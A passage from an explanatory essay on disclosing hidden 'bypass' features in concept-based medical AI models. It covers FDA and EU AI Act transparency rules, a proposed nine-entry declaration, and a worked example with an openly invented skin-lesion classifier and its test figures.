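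The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts have agreed on non-binding principles for medical devices that use machine learning, which the FDA announced on 13 June 2024 (*CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2024). The FDA's full text, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, recommends explaining a model's "logic", meaning how it reaches its output, when this information is "available and easily understood". That condition could exempt a bypass, because nobody easily understands several hundred unnamed features. The principles also recommend disclosing known failure modes and other limitations, which fits a bypass better.

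The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell deployers, such as hospitals. Its *Annex IV* page lists what the Act requires in the technical documentation, which is mainly for regulators. The last column of the table is an interpretation, not part of the law.

| Clause | What the provider must supply | What it could cover |
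|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2) | Instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear | Any claim that the displayed concepts produced the diagnosis |
| Article 13(3)(b)(iv) | Where applicable, the system's capabilities for providing information that helps explain its output | How much of the decision the concepts leave unexplained |
| Article 13(3)(b)(vii) | Where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output | The existence of the bypass and how much it matters |
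| Article 13(3)(d) | Measures for human oversight, including technical aids to interpretation | Whether correcting a concept can change the decision |
| Annex IV, 2(b) | The general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them | Why the developer added a bypass |
| Annex IV, 2(c) | How the software components feed into each other | The bypass itself |
| Annex IV, 2(g) | The tests used, their metrics and signed reports | Results of a switch-off or editing test, if the developer ran one |

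Neither of these texts mentions bypasses, nor do TRIPOD+AI, the transparency principles or the original model cards proposal. Annex IV 2(c) comes closest, because an accurate description of how the components connect would have to include a bypass. The words "where applicable" in Article 13 give a provider some room to argue that accuracy figures and a list of concepts are enough. Instructions that misdescribe how the model reaches a diagnosis would be harder to defend, because instructions have to be correct.

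These duties don't apply yet. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Most diagnostic software falls into the second group because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

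The rules for medical devices could change again before 2028. On 3 December 2026, a European Parliament committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove AI Act requirements that duplicate device law and to have the Commission propose tailored rules instead. The full Parliament should vote between 14 and 17 December, before it negotiates with national governments in the Council, according to the Romanian news site Calea Europeană (*PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). So developers can't yet be sure which of these clauses will apply to a skin-lesion model.

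### A proposed declaration

The nine entries below are a proposal, as none of the rules above requires a declaration in this form. Annex IV requires reports on the tests a developer has used, but it doesn't specify a switch-off test or a test that edits the concepts.

1. Every input to the head, and the precision at which it receives the displayed scores. The other entries depend on this list being complete, and anyone with the code can check it. The list should include any rules and weights that the model chooses for each patient.
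2. The width and source of each bypass. The width is how many unnamed numbers it supplies. The source helps readers work out what those numbers might contain. For example, features from the whole photograph can include a ruler or a pen mark beside the lesion.
3. Any limit that training placed on the bypass, such as dropout or a penalty, with its settings. This entry shows whether the head has learned to work without the bypass, which the architecture doesn't reveal.
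4. The replacement value in the switch-off test. In the small model with two inputs, a different replacement changed the agreement from 90% to 50%. Developers should choose the value before they see the results, and repeat the test with a second one.
5. Agreement between decisions with the bypass on and off, overall, for each patient group and for each diagnosis the model gives. A high overall figure can hide a group of patients, or a rare diagnosis, for which the model needs the bypass.
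6. The share of decisions that change when someone edits the concepts. This shows whether the concepts affect decisions while the bypass is on. The entry should state which edits the developer made and how many true corrections turned a right decision into a wrong one.
7. Accuracy in concepts-only mode, meaning with the bypass off. This tells a hospital what it would lose by turning the bypass off permanently. Developers should report missed disease and false alarms separately, because their consequences differ.
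8. What happens to the bypass when a user corrects a concept. It might stay fixed, change with the correction or switch off. If the diagnosis doesn't change, the doctor needs to know whether the old evidence is still affecting it.
9. The exact wording shown to users. Most doctors will see nothing else from the declaration, and a reviewer can compare the wording with the other eight entries.

A developer who traces the head of a strict bottleneck and finds no bypass can write "none" in the second entry and skip the rest, except for the wording. Each new version of a model needs a new declaration, because retraining can change the results even when the architecture stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues show this in one of their example cards, where two versions of a toxic-comment classifier treat words such as "gay" and "lesbian" very differently.

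### A declaration for an invented model

The model and its results are invented. The model classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or benign, displays eight concept scores and has a linear head. The test set contains 2,000 lesions from different patients, 400 of them melanomas. The photographs show lighter skin in 1,600 cases and darker skin in 400.

| Field | Entry for the invented model |
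|---|---|
| 1. Inputs to the head | The eight displayed scores, exactly as shown (two decimal places), and 64 unnamed image features |
| 2. Width and source of the bypass | 64 numbers, which the backbone computes from the whole photograph |
| 3. Limits in training | Dropout set all 64 numbers to zero with a probability of 0.3; no penalty on disagreement |
| 4. Replacement value | Zero, as in training; values from other patients in a second test |
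| 5. Agreement with the bypass off | Overall: 92.4% (1,848 of 2,000), or 91.7% with the second replacement<br>Lighter skin: 95.0% (1,520 of 1,600)<br>Darker skin: 82.0% (328 of 400)<br>Lesions normally called melanoma: 77.5% (372 of 480)<br>Lesions normally called benign: 97.1% (1,476 of 1,520) |
| 6. Decisions changed by editing concepts | All eight scores copied from a lesion with the opposite decision: 59.0% changed (1,180 of 2,000), against 100% in a strict bottleneck<br>Lesions for which no set of scores can change the decision: 15.5% (310)<br>Up to three wrong scores corrected: 49 decisions became right and 14 became wrong |
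| 7. Accuracy in concepts-only mode | 86.2%, against 90.0% with the bypass<br>Melanomas found: 270 of 400, against 340<br>Benign lesions recognised: 1,454 of 1,600, against 1,460 |
| 8. Bypass after a correction | Keeps the values computed from the photograph |
| 9. Wording with a melanoma result | "This result also uses image features that have no names and are not shown. Without them, more than 1 in 5 melanoma results would change to benign." |

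An overall agreement of 92.4% can hide many missed melanomas. Switching the bypass off changes 152 decisions, 108 of them from melanoma to benign. In 78 of those 108 cases, the lesion is a melanoma. The model finds 8 other melanomas only with the bypass off, so the net loss is 70. A hospital that used this model in concepts-only mode could trust its explanations more, but the model would miss nearly a third of melanomas.

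Darker skin appears in a fifth of the photographs but accounts for 72 of the 152 changed decisions. This may be because the concept scores are less accurate on darker skin, so the model depends more on unnamed features there. The developer could check this by comparing the scores with dermatologists' labels, separately for darker and lighter skin.

The results for the sixth entry would matter most to a dermatologist who wants to correct the model. Copying a full set of scores from a lesion with the opposite decision changes the diagnosis in 59% of cases, so the concepts have some influence. For 310 lesions, though, the bypass contributes so much that no correction could change the diagnosis.

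### Wording for users

The ninth entry would be misleading if it read "Diagnosed as melanoma because of an irregular border and a blue-whitish veil." The declaration doesn't establish that those two concepts caused the diagnosis, even though the model gave both high scores and diagnosed melanoma. For 108 of the 480 melanoma results, the concepts alone would have led to a benign diagnosis. Even in the other 372, the head might have reached the same answer from the unnamed features.

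"The listed concepts explain 92.4% of diagnoses" would be misleading for the same reason, although the number is correct. "Based on the findings below" is vaguer, but most readers would probably assume the list was complete.

The wording in the table avoids these mistakes because it mentions the hidden inputs and gives a consequence the developer measured. It uses the figure for melanoma results instead of the overall figure, since a doctor reading it has a melanoma result on the screen.

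An average doesn't show whether a particular patient's diagnosis depends on the bypass. If the software runs both modes for every patient, it can add a warning when the decisions differ: "From the listed findings alone, the model would have given 'benign'." It could also warn users when no correction can change the result. The FDA principles support this in general terms, since they suggest on-screen warnings for outputs with certain features.

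Doctors could misread the first warning as a sign that the diagnosis is probably wrong. In the invented test set, melanoma results that would carry the warning are right 72% of the time (78 of 108), compared with 70% for the rest (262 of 372). The warning means that the displayed concepts don't account for the diagnosis, which isn't a reason to dismiss the diagnosis here. A developer should calculate both percentages before choosing the wording. If they are similar, the warning should include a sentence such as "Results like this one are right about as often as others."

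### Unread fields and misleading scores

One objection to the declaration is that developers would leave it blank and users wouldn't read it. Existing checklists give some reason to worry. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* scored 325 studies against CLAIM, and on average they earned 19.8 of the 38 points for methods. The dental review *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* found that authors consistently described their model's architecture but only one study reported explainability methods. If developers treated the declaration the same way, they would fill in the first two entries and skip the tests.

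There is less evidence about readers. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. Documentation may influence which models people choose, though a download doesn't show that anyone read the technical details. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) mentions a concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

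The objection is a good reason to keep most of the declaration away from doctors, who need only the ninth entry and perhaps a warning about the current patient. The other eight are for people who buy, approve or audit models. Developers also have less work than nine entries might suggest. They already know the answers to the first three and the eighth, and most of the test results come from running the head again on the same test set. Getting experts to label the concepts is the most expensive part, and the developer needs those labels for the correction test but not for the switch-off test.

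The other objection is that a published score becomes a target. A buyer who demanded 95% agreement would reject the invented model at 92.4%, but the developer could pass without changing the model at all. Agreement is 78.5% for true melanomas and 95.9% for benign lesions. Melanomas make up 20% of the test set, and if the developer reduced that share to 5%, the overall figure would become

$$0.05\times78.5\%+0.95\times95.9\%=95.0\%.$$

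Agreement for lesions that the model calls melanoma would rise only from 77.5% to 78.1%. This is one reason to publish results for each diagnosis and to avoid setting a pass mark for the overall score.

Moving hidden information from the bypass into the displayed scores would also raise agreement. Buyers should therefore ask about concept accuracy, meaning how well the displayed scores match experts' labels, and be suspicious if it falls between versions while agreement improves.

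Mitchell and colleagues accept that model cards depend on the honesty of the people who write them, and doubt that cards can be standardised enough to prevent misleading results. They recommend other checks as well, including third-party audits. Developers could make this declaration easier to audit by publishing a file with one row for each test case. Each row would give the displayed scores, the decisions with the bypass on and off, the correct diagnosis and the patient group. Anyone could then recalculate the fifth and seventh entries for the mix of patients at their own hospital, without access to the model.

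Such a file could sometimes expose an undeclared bypass. If two lesions have identical scores but different decisions, and the head receives the scores exactly as shown, some other input must have caused the difference. Exact matches would be rare with eight scores given to two decimal places, but common in models that mark each concept only as present or absent. Finding no such pair wouldn't prove that there was no bypass, so an auditor would still need the code to check the first entry. The auditor would also need to run the model on new cases to tell whether the developer had altered the results.
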